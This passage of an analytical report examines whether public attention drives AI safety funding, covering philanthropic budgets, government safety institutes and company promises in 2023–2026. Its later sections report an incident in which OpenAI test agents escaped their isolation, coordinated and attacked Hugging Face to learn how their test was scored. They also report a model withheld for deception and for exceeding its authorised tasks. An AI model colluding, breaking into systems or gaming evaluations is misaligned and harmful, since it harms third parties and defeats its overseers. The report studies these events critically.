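Neither reason refers to the press or public opinion. This is some evidence against a direct effect of attention, but funders rarely admit to following headlines, and they may not know what influenced them. The post was also meant to recruit staff and founders, who would probably find a forecast about technology more inspiring than details of a donor's share portfolio.

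Coefficient is expanding in areas that have nothing to do with AI news, which supports the stated explanation that expected new money affects its giving. In July 2026 it gave $1 billion to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, after planning to give it $175 million for the year. In an online discussion started by Dalva, Moskovitz described the policy as "surging budgets in 2026 across all categories".

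Coefficient's biosecurity grants are another useful comparison, because biosecurity had no product that drew public attention as ChatGPT did for AI. These grants rose 117%, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, slightly faster than its AI grants, and had passed $150 million by September 2026. Biosecurity is an imperfect control because AI could help someone make a biological weapon, so concern about AI might lead the same donors to fund both. Malaria nets are a better control, and funding for global health has also grown very quickly.

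The capabilities reason is harder to check. AI's share of the budget grew in 2025, which would be expected whether the funder was responding to capabilities or to public attention. In his March 2026 letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise much that year because staff would be busy setting up new organisations, but by May the expected total was about $1 billion. In between, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find security flaws in every major operating system, and coding agents were becoming widely known. A funder could have reacted to the models' capabilities, to their fame or to the growing value of the companies that made them.

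### A handful of donors

Manifund's estimates for all 13 funders add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. The totals count some money twice because Coefficient also funds other organisations on the list, but the field depends on very few people.

Even growth at an apparently separate fund can come from the same donor. SFF recommended $63.1 million in its largest funding round of 2026, of which Moskovitz, who had not taken part before, was due to provide $29 million. Tallinn's contribution was $34.1 million, almost the same as the $34.3 million SFF had recommended the year before. On these figures, Tallinn's giving through SFF hardly changed between a year of disappointment and a year of alarm, although he also offered up to $10 million to Lightcone Commons, a similar new scheme.

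There are too few large donors, and only three or four comparable years, for any statistical test to separate the effect of attention from those of its confounders. A single decision by Moskovitz can outweigh everything thousands of smaller donors give. Donors' reasons for giving are also hard to separate from their wealth, much of which now comes from AI.

Several of the field's main funders were early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large investment round, worth $124 million, in May 2021. Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic also took part. Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, funds safety research, and Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million in 2026. All four may since have sold or given away some of their shares, but a rise in Anthropic's value would have made them richer at the same time,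 and an increase in their combined giving could look like a response to the news.

### What the share offerings could bring

AI companies could soon produce many more such donors. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at Stripe, estimated that the new philanthropic assets total $370 billion. The largest item is the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, worth about $220 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches its employees' donations. If donors gave away a tenth of the $370 billion every year, all causes together would receive about $37 billion a year.

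Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so most of this depends on initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares on a stock exchange. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after its IPO raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At that price, the founders' pledge is worth $112 billion, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the same valuation.

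OpenAI has not gone public. In September it ruled out a 2026 IPO, with Sam Altman citing safety risks (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). By 1 December it was aiming for the first half of 2027. It had also cut its target valuation in its current fundraising from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation has already begun making grants, but it will find it easier to turn its stake into cash after an IPO.

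Only a small part of these fortunes is likely to reach AI safety. Chuzeville (2026) models this in *AI safety philanthropic capital* by reducing the gross figure step by step.

| Step | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Shares held by the OpenAI Foundation and pledged by Anthropic's founders and employees | $310.7 billion |
| Money available for strict AI safety work in 2028, after allowing for when owners can sell, how much they give each year and which causes they choose | $6.84 billion |
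| Amount the field could use responsibly that year | $0.92 billion |

About 2% of the assets would become money for AI safety in 2028, and the field could use only 13% of that. Funders would have to hold the rest or spend it on training and new organisations. In the model, the field is not large enough to use the full amount until 2033.

Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and parts of it already look out of date. Safety funding in 2025 is $220 million in the model, well below the $351 million from Coefficient alone. If the starting point were Manifund's figure of $566 million, the projected rise by 2028 would be about 12-fold instead of 31-fold. The estimate of what the field can use also looks low, since Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, although grantees will spend some of that in later years. The founders' pool is $78.3 billion in the model, but their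 pledge was worth $112 billion at the IPO.

The result depends most on which causes donors choose, and nobody can know that yet. In the model, the Anthropic founders give more to AI safety each year than the OpenAI Foundation does, although their pool is little more than a third as large. But the founders may prefer global health or animal welfare. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said he had almost no idea how much of the new money would come to Coefficient, because the donors are separate individuals.

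Donors can also delay or change their minds. The founders' pledge is "voluntary, revocable", according to the headline of Canelakes (2026). Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, but many can't sell or give away most of the rest until spring 2027. Some will use donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose the charities later. Fortune (2026) reports that these funds pay out only about a quarter of their assets each year.

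The IPO therefore came too late to have funded the growth of 2025 and most of 2026. Donors could still have given more because they expected it, as Coefficient's second reason implies, since donors who expect a lot of new money to arrive have less reason to save their own.

### From product sales to safety grants

Enthusiasm for AI products may thus fund AI safety indirectly. When customers pay for a product, the company's revenue grows, investors value its shares more highly, and shareholders who care about safety have more to give. This doesn't require journalists to write about safety or donors to follow the news.

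The evidence for the early links is strong. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up about 1,300% on a year earlier (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). The evidence for the last link is also good, since Coefficient names both company revenue and expected donors among its reasons for expanding.

The effect of public attention on valuations is less certain. Investors look at sales as well as headlines, and a bank can buy coding agents for thousands of employees without appearing in the news. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion in September, after months in which coverage of AI had declined and GPT-5 had disappointed many users. This suggests that valuations don't simply follow the public mood.

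Anthropic's record IPO went ahead despite public alarm about AI. Its shares opened 34% above the offer price, and protesters outside the exchange that day demanded a freeze on AI. Altman, however, gave safety as a reason for OpenAI to wait. If fear of AI delays an IPO, it also delays some of the money that could go towards making AI safer.

Relying on the Anthropic founders' pledge makes safety funding depend on the stock market. On the company's first day of trading, its share price fell from $111.50 at the open to about $95 by early afternoon. That cut the value of the pledge by roughly $22 billion, about 40 times what Manifund's 13 funders gave to AI safety in all of 2025. A crash in AI shares could reduce safety budgets for years without reducing the danger from the models.

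A donor with a fortune in AI shares stands to lose from strict limits on AI, which may affect which work gets money. Some funders take precautions. By default, Coefficient donates any stake in AI companies that it acquires through its investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. The Astralis Foundation, which funds safety work in Europe and Asia, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. But financial interest doesn't always decide what a donor supports. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round, lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI among his priorities for SFF.

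## What government and company budgets show

Governments and AI companies made many of their first safety promises in 2023, when attention was rising steeply. Some promised a specific sum of money, number of staff or share of their computing power, which can be compared with what they delivered.

### Britain's institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which was meant both to work on safety and to help Britain build and adopt its own AI models. By the Bletchley summit that November, ministers had turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. They promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided that it still needed the money.

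Labour won power in July 2024 and kept the institute, now called the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the new government allocated it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025), the ministry that runs the institute, budgeted £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, enough "to maintain current operations". That comes to £306 million over five years, about three times the original sum. But with inflation at 2% a year, the last £60 million would buy what about £57 million buys in 2026/27.

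In October 2026, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, this would raise its annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. The same security package included £165 million for work on biological threats and £130 million for cyber defence. Only the institute's £120 million, 29% of the total, clearly counts as safety funding in the narrow sense.

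Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the extra money to the year's security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which had put governments under pressure to act. The timing fits this explanation, since a year earlier the ministry had planned flat funding until 2030. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, already expected before the July break-in to give about $1 billion. The incidents may also have persuaded ministers directly by showing what the models could do, and ministers would have learned about the models' progress from the institute's own tests even in a quiet year for news.

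The institute also raises money from others. Its Alignment Project pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The project began with £15 million in July 2025, when news coverage was declining, and Manifund now describes it as a pooled fund of over £27 million. The backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, but Manifund doesn't say how much each gave, so it is unclear how much of the fund is government money.

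### The American centre

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit. The institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, but Congress provided no new money for it. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024) reports that NIST gave the institute up to $10 million from its research budget, which Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million.

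| Fiscal year | What happened | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | NIST takes money from its other research | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | President Biden requests an increase for NIST's AI work, including the institute, but Congress leaves the research budget flat | $47.7 million requested |
| 2026 | Congress sets aside money for the centre | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | President Trump requests an expansion | $27 million requested |

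The centre thus had about the same budget in 2026 as in its first year, although the Trump administration had relaunched it in 2025 as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*).

The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the centre could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026), so the 2027 request did not come from the alarm of summer 2026. By 16 June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presented the expansion as part of the president's budget, with a slightly higher total of $28 million. The same budget would cut NIST's quantum and biotechnology research by about a third, so the centre was an exception to wider cuts.

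Not all of the new money would go towards preventing severe harm. In its request, NIST allotted $11 million to rapid testing, which covers national security threats but also the performance of American and foreign models. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

In June, before the break-in, a House committee voted unanimously to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Authorising either amount would only permit the spending, since Congress provides the money in separate bills.

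After the break-in, the centre became weaker in some ways. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that it still received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent director. The administration had fired one within days of hiring them in April, and the replacement had resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

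NIST had chosen publication as the measure of the centre's success. Its budget request forecast eight published evaluation reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it.

By then the administration had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Some critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might soften the centre's findings to please technology companies. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

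More money would not bring staff quickly. NIST had 93 positions for all its AI work in 2026, and only some of those were at the centre. The request would add 34 positions, with budgeted salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000 for most of the scientists and engineers. In late 2026, the small organisation that runs grant rounds for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was offering engineers $250,000 to $350,000, and frontier AI companies can pay far more.

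### Europe's AI Office

The European Commission founded its AI Office on 24 January 2024 to oversee the AI Act, according to OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). That May, the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff (Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*). Two years later it had over 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to a commissioner's reply to a member of the European Parliament quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In August 2026, Forkast reported that further hiring would bring the total to about 165.

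It is also unclear whether 140 staff were ever enough. Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office has too few people for its duties. He cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that at least 160 staff should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the present safety unit, although other staff may do some of the supervising.

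On 2 August 2026, the office gained the power to demand documents, examine models and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The change came weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, but legislators had set the date two years earlier.

### Do the institutions outlast the alarm?

All three bodies still exist, as Downs would have predicted. This is weak evidence for his theory, however, because the bodies are only about three years old and attention has never fallen back to its pre-ChatGPT level.

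The American centre has survived, but its purpose has changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers among the centre's duties, but it also lists protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Counting only which organisations survived would make this centre and the British institute look equally successful.

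The British institute's funding appears to rise with public attention without falling when attention fades. It received a large sum at the first peak, steady money in the lull and an increase at the next peak. The American centre started at the first peak with at most a tenth of the British sum, and its funding stayed at that level. Both governments faced the same news in 2026, so publicity cannot explain why only Britain promised more money that autumn. The European office depends least on public attention, because a law requires the Commission to do the office's work.

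### What companies promised in 2023

In October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies announced an AI Safety Fund of over $10 million. The four companies were the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The fund pays outside researchers to study frontier models and test them for danger.

They did deliver the money, but the fund has stayed small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a second group of 11 projects, which received a little over $5 million in total. The projects included work on detecting AI agents that scheme against their users and on whether models help people carry out biological attacks. The Forum chose them from more than 100 proposals, so a shortage of applicants doesn't explain the fund's size. The Forum still puts the fund's total at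 "over $10 million" and says it will spend what remains on narrower projects. Even if the companies had paid the full $10 million, their contribution would be a thousandth of the investment in OpenAI that Microsoft announced in January 2023.

OpenAI made a much larger promise on 5 July 2023, when it said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work of a new "superalignment" team. The team was set up to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.

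OpenAI's promise covered only the computing capacity it had secured up to that date, so it was smaller than it sounded. If a company with 100 units of capacity set aside 20 for safety and then tripled its total every year, safety's share would fall from 20% to about 7% after one year and just over 2% after two. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while devoting a rapidly shrinking share of its computing capacity to safety.

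By most accounts, OpenAI did not give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams, so some of the work continued, but outsiders could no longer see how much.

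Public attention to AI had levelled off by then, but that is not the only possible reason. OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 with Sutskever's support, and employees forced Altman's return within days. The team might have lost Sutskever's protection inside the company even with heavy press coverage of superintelligence.

### What companies promised in 2026

The commitments Anthropic and OpenAI made in autumn 2026 concern access more than money. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently,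 although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask its examiners to leave. Still, an outsider working inside the company can notice things that its reports omit, such as a safety team that never gets the computers it was promised.

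In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

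Withholding a finished model is better evidence of commitment than a new fund would be, since the company loses sales and may lose customers to rivals. But the delay was short, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Public alarm may have influenced the decision to withhold the model, because another incident so soon after the break-in would have been very damaging. The company also had a commercial reason, as few banks would buy an agent that deceives them and ignores its instructions.

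### Why nobody can total company safety spending

That mixture of motives makes company safety spending hard to measure. Companies also do not use a common definition of safety work or publish comparable accounts of it.

A hypothetical company employs 1,000 researchers, each costing $1 million a year. Forty study whether models deceive people, 160 train models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and 100 protect the company's models from theft. The other 700 make the models more capable. The company could honestly report safety spending of $40 million, $200 million or $300 million, depending on whether it counted only the first group, the first two or all three.

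Some published figures give partial clues.

| Proxy | Figure | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grants to outside researchers | Over $10 million in the AI Safety Fund since 2023 | Includes philanthropic money and leaves out all work inside the companies |
| Computing power | 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | A promise, which OpenAI apparently did not keep |
| Research papers | 80 on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 | Misses unpublished work and says nothing about cost |
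| Free use of models | Up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for Britain's AI biosecurity laboratory | Supports defence against disease more than control of AI |

The paper count comes from *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) by Delaney, Guest and Williams. It averages fewer than three papers a month from three leading AI companies combined, but a company may keep its most useful safety research private to protect trade secrets or to avoid revealing a weakness that attackers could exploit.

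The credits are worth £200 million at the prices OpenAI and Anthropic charge, roughly 27 times the size of the AI Safety Fund. Providing the service probably costs the companies less, and the laboratory may not use all the credits.

Spending on capabilities is easier to estimate because so much of it goes to computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, not counting salaries. The three main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave about $215 million that year. If OpenAI had used 5% of its research computing for safety, that computing would have been worth about $250 million, more than the three funders gave combined.

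The unknown part of safety funding could be larger than the part researchers have counted. Philanthropic totals can show whether donors followed public attention, but not whether total safety spending did. A company could also double its safety spending and still see it shrink relative to capabilities spending. If it spent $100 million on safety and $5 billion on capabilities one year, then $200 million and $15 billion the next, the ratio would go from 1:50 to 1:75.

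### Promises that outsiders can check

Governments kept their 2023 promises better than OpenAI kept its largest one, probably because outsiders could check what governments had done. When a member of the European Parliament asked how many people worked at the AI Office, a commissioner had to give a number. Nobody outside OpenAI could make the company disclose how much computing power its superalignment team was using.

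Cost probably mattered as well. The founders of the AI Safety Fund paid what they had promised, which was cheap for them. Setting aside a fifth of its computing power would have been expensive for OpenAI, because it could have used the same computers to train or run products. There are too few cases to tell which reason mattered more, and journalists are also more likely to write about a broken promise than one that a company quietly keeps.

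Outsiders may be able to check what an organisation does without being able to enforce changes. Members of Congress asked in August why the American centre had stopped publishing, and it was still not publishing in November. The voluntary safety pact that President Trump requested from AI companies in September has a similar weakness. He asked for "tremendous self-policing", but ABC News reported that his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

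The embedded evaluators make company promises easier to check, at least while both companies want them. The hardest test of this arrangement will probably come when an evaluator writes something damaging while few people are paying attention to AI. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 won't depend on the companies' goodwill in the same way.

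## Two episodes followed closely: the disappointment of 2025 and the break-in of 2026

Annual totals can't show whether a response began before or after the event that supposedly caused it. Two episodes are recent enough to follow more closely. The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 made AI seem less powerful than people had expected, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made it seem more dangerous.

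### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after two years of speculation about how large a leap it would be. Altman said using it was like talking to an expert with a doctorate. On the first day, GPT-5 seemed much less capable than it was because of a fault in the software that chose which version of the model would answer. Many users were also upset that OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, an older model whose manner they liked, and the company soon brought it back for paying customers.

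By at least one measure, GPT-5 was about as good as expected from the trend. METR estimates the length of software task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length was about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, against about an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released that April. But OpenAI had released several improved models since GPT-4, so people who had been using them saw only the last, small improvement.

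Later that month, *The GenAI Divide*, a report from a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became famous for the claim that 95% of companies' AI projects were failing. Among the organisations it covered, 60% had considered AI tools built for a particular business task, 20% had tried one in a pilot and 5% had put one into regular use. But the 5% is a share of all the organisations, including those that never tried such a tool. Of those that ran a pilot, about a quarter succeeded.

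Altman told reporters in August that investors were overexcited about AI, and on 19 August shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 3.5%. In October the Bank of England warned that the market could fall sharply. Yet by the end of that month Nvidia had become the first company worth $5 trillion, and OpenAI's employees had sold shares at a $500 billion valuation, up from $300 billion in the spring. People who owned AI shares, including some who fund safety work, generally got richer while commentators talked about a bubble.

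Some officials took the disappointment as proof that the warnings had been wrong. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "doomer narratives" had failed because no company's model was racing ahead of the others. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent human-level AI a harmful distraction.

One weak launch is poor evidence about where AI will be in ten years. People who doubt the technology can also still support regulating it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that language models are overrated, thought GPT-5 had proved him right, but he had also sat beside Altman at the Senate hearing of May 2023 and asked for a new agency to regulate AI.

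### What happened to policy and money afterwards

The White House opposed state AI laws before the disappointment. In its AI Action Plan, published two weeks before GPT-5, it told agencies to keep AI money away from states with burdensome rules. That December, Trump went further with an order against state AI laws. Leading the Future, the campaign fund against strict AI rules, was announced less than three weeks after GPT-5 came out, so its backers had probably begun planning it before the release.

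Legislators had also proposed the main safety bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, months before GPT-5 came out, and both became law after it. On 29 September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced another bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. In October the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories ranged from leading AI researchers to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

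Safety funding also kept rising, because Coefficient Giving had already decided to expand. The disappointment may still have had effects that are hard to see. New York's governor might have insisted on a stronger RAISE Act in December if GPT-5 had frightened people, but companies and the White House were also pressuring her.

### Coding agents bring attention back

Interest revived because the next products were useful. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, and over the following weeks many programmers began giving it whole projects instead of single questions. In January 2026 the company released Cowork, a similar agent for office work. Shares in software and data companies fell sharply in early February, after Anthropic added tools for legal and other professional tasks. Investors who had feared six months earlier that AI was too weak to justify its cost now feared that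 it could ruin companies that sell software.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained about such swings in a January essay. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he thought that talk of doom had been exaggerated when it peaked in 2023 and 2024, but that the later enthusiasm for AI's opportunities ignored real threats. He also thought that the world was much closer to danger in 2026 than in 2023.

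Politicians began to react that spring. On 7 April Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. This pushed the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for new models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 4 June Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and said that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code (Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*). That month Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

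All of this preceded the break-in, as did the bipartisan House draft bill that would have required audits of frontier developers. Attention was already rising quickly, and several proposals that became prominent in the autumn existed by then.

### The break-in and its investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone, and left off the safeguards it applies to customers' use. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how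 the test was scored.

The public learned of this in stages. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was (Willison, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own and said they had been after the test's solutions. The investigators later thought a somewhat different motive was most likely.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices for six days, spread over three visits, and published their findings on 26 August. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. That was too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

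OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information. The investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Its staff also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected some decisions about wording, but they stood by their conclusions.

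### What came after, and what had already begun

| Date in 2026 | Response | Under way before the break-in? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Partly. Anthropic had asked for an option to pause in June |
| 12 September | The heads of four leading AI companies back a slower pace | Partly. Amodei already held this view |
| 29 September to mid-October | The White House makes an accord with AI companies and forms a task force | Partly. The administration had been vetting models since the spring |
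| October and November | Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside the companies | Mostly new, although METR already tested their models |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | No |
| November | Amodei outlines legislation for frontier AI | Partly. He had called for mandatory testing in July |
| 30 November | Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on AI's abilities | No sign of it |
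| Early December | Three frontier AI bills are before Congress | One of the three developed from the June draft |

The employees' letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, signed it. They asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. He also told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow down, and that the break-in had led OpenAI to pause its training.

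Other campaigns competed for attention in the same week. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists Amodei's call for mandatory safety testing, a letter organised by Nvidia's chief executive in support of openly available models, and an essay by Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in favour of giving everyone powerful AI. The fight over open models had little to do with the break-in, so a count of AI stories for late July would mix coverage of the two.

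The largest political reaction came in September, two months after the attack. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay warning that rogue agents might take over the internet in as little as six months. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Berkowitz presents this as a sudden change, especially for Musk, but Musk and Altman were partly returning to positions they took in 2023, when Musk signed the letter calling for a pause and Altman asked for licensing.

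Sacks, who had left the administration by then, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they only wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. Amodei had acknowledged that under his own plan, democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies were ahead of China's.

The proposals became more specific in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. According to The Next Web, they suggested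 measuring AI's lead over humans by how well a model predicts text. Within days Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that companies could easily game that measure. By early December the companies agreed that they should pace development but still disagreed about how to measure the pace.

### The White House

On 14 September Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported.

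The administration then did a good deal, even though it thought the danger was a hoax. On 29 September it announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with them rather than regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump also signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026)), a change that did not make models safer.

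The task force that followed had more substance. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead this "Super Intelligence Force". It adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by 4 December the task force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

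Public pressure is one possible reason for the change. An election was a month away, and 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in an AP-NORC poll reported by Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But the auditor deadline came after the election, and the administration had been examining new models since Mythos. Officials may instead have learned more about what the models could do.

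### The dispute over how journalists reported it

A reporter for Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page account of the break-in to a science fiction novel. Later coverage described the agents' messages as evidence of an "emergent AI society", and some commentators wrote of civilisations.

The journalist Eoin Higgins thought this coverage repeated the industry's own publicity. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), he argued that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that talk of rogue AI distracted people from that failure. He pointed out that an OpenAI engineer had called the incident a "watershed moment" at a security conference, which made the company's products sound formidable. He also noted that METR's investigation did not cover how good OpenAI's safeguards were. Others had made similar arguments, including in the *Bulletin of the Atomic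 Scientists*.

OpenAI's own publications support much of this. The company deliberately left its usual safeguards off, so this dangerous test had less monitoring than an ordinary customer's session. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that its customer guardrails would have flagged the agents' actions as unsafe (OpenAI).

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in a statement that OpenAI published with its disclosure that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that defenders everywhere needed access to AI. His staff had used openly available models to reconstruct the attack. Delangue has a commercial interest in openness, because his company hosts open models. He also called the incident possibly the first of its kind.

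Higgins is less convincing about what the agents did. He wrote that they were coordinating as OpenAI had instructed. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, and that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned task. Higgins also mocked a congressman, Ted Lieu, for saying that the agents had chosen a leader and had "kamikaze" members. Lieu's language was lurid, but the investigators found one agent that gave out hundreds of assignments, and others that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

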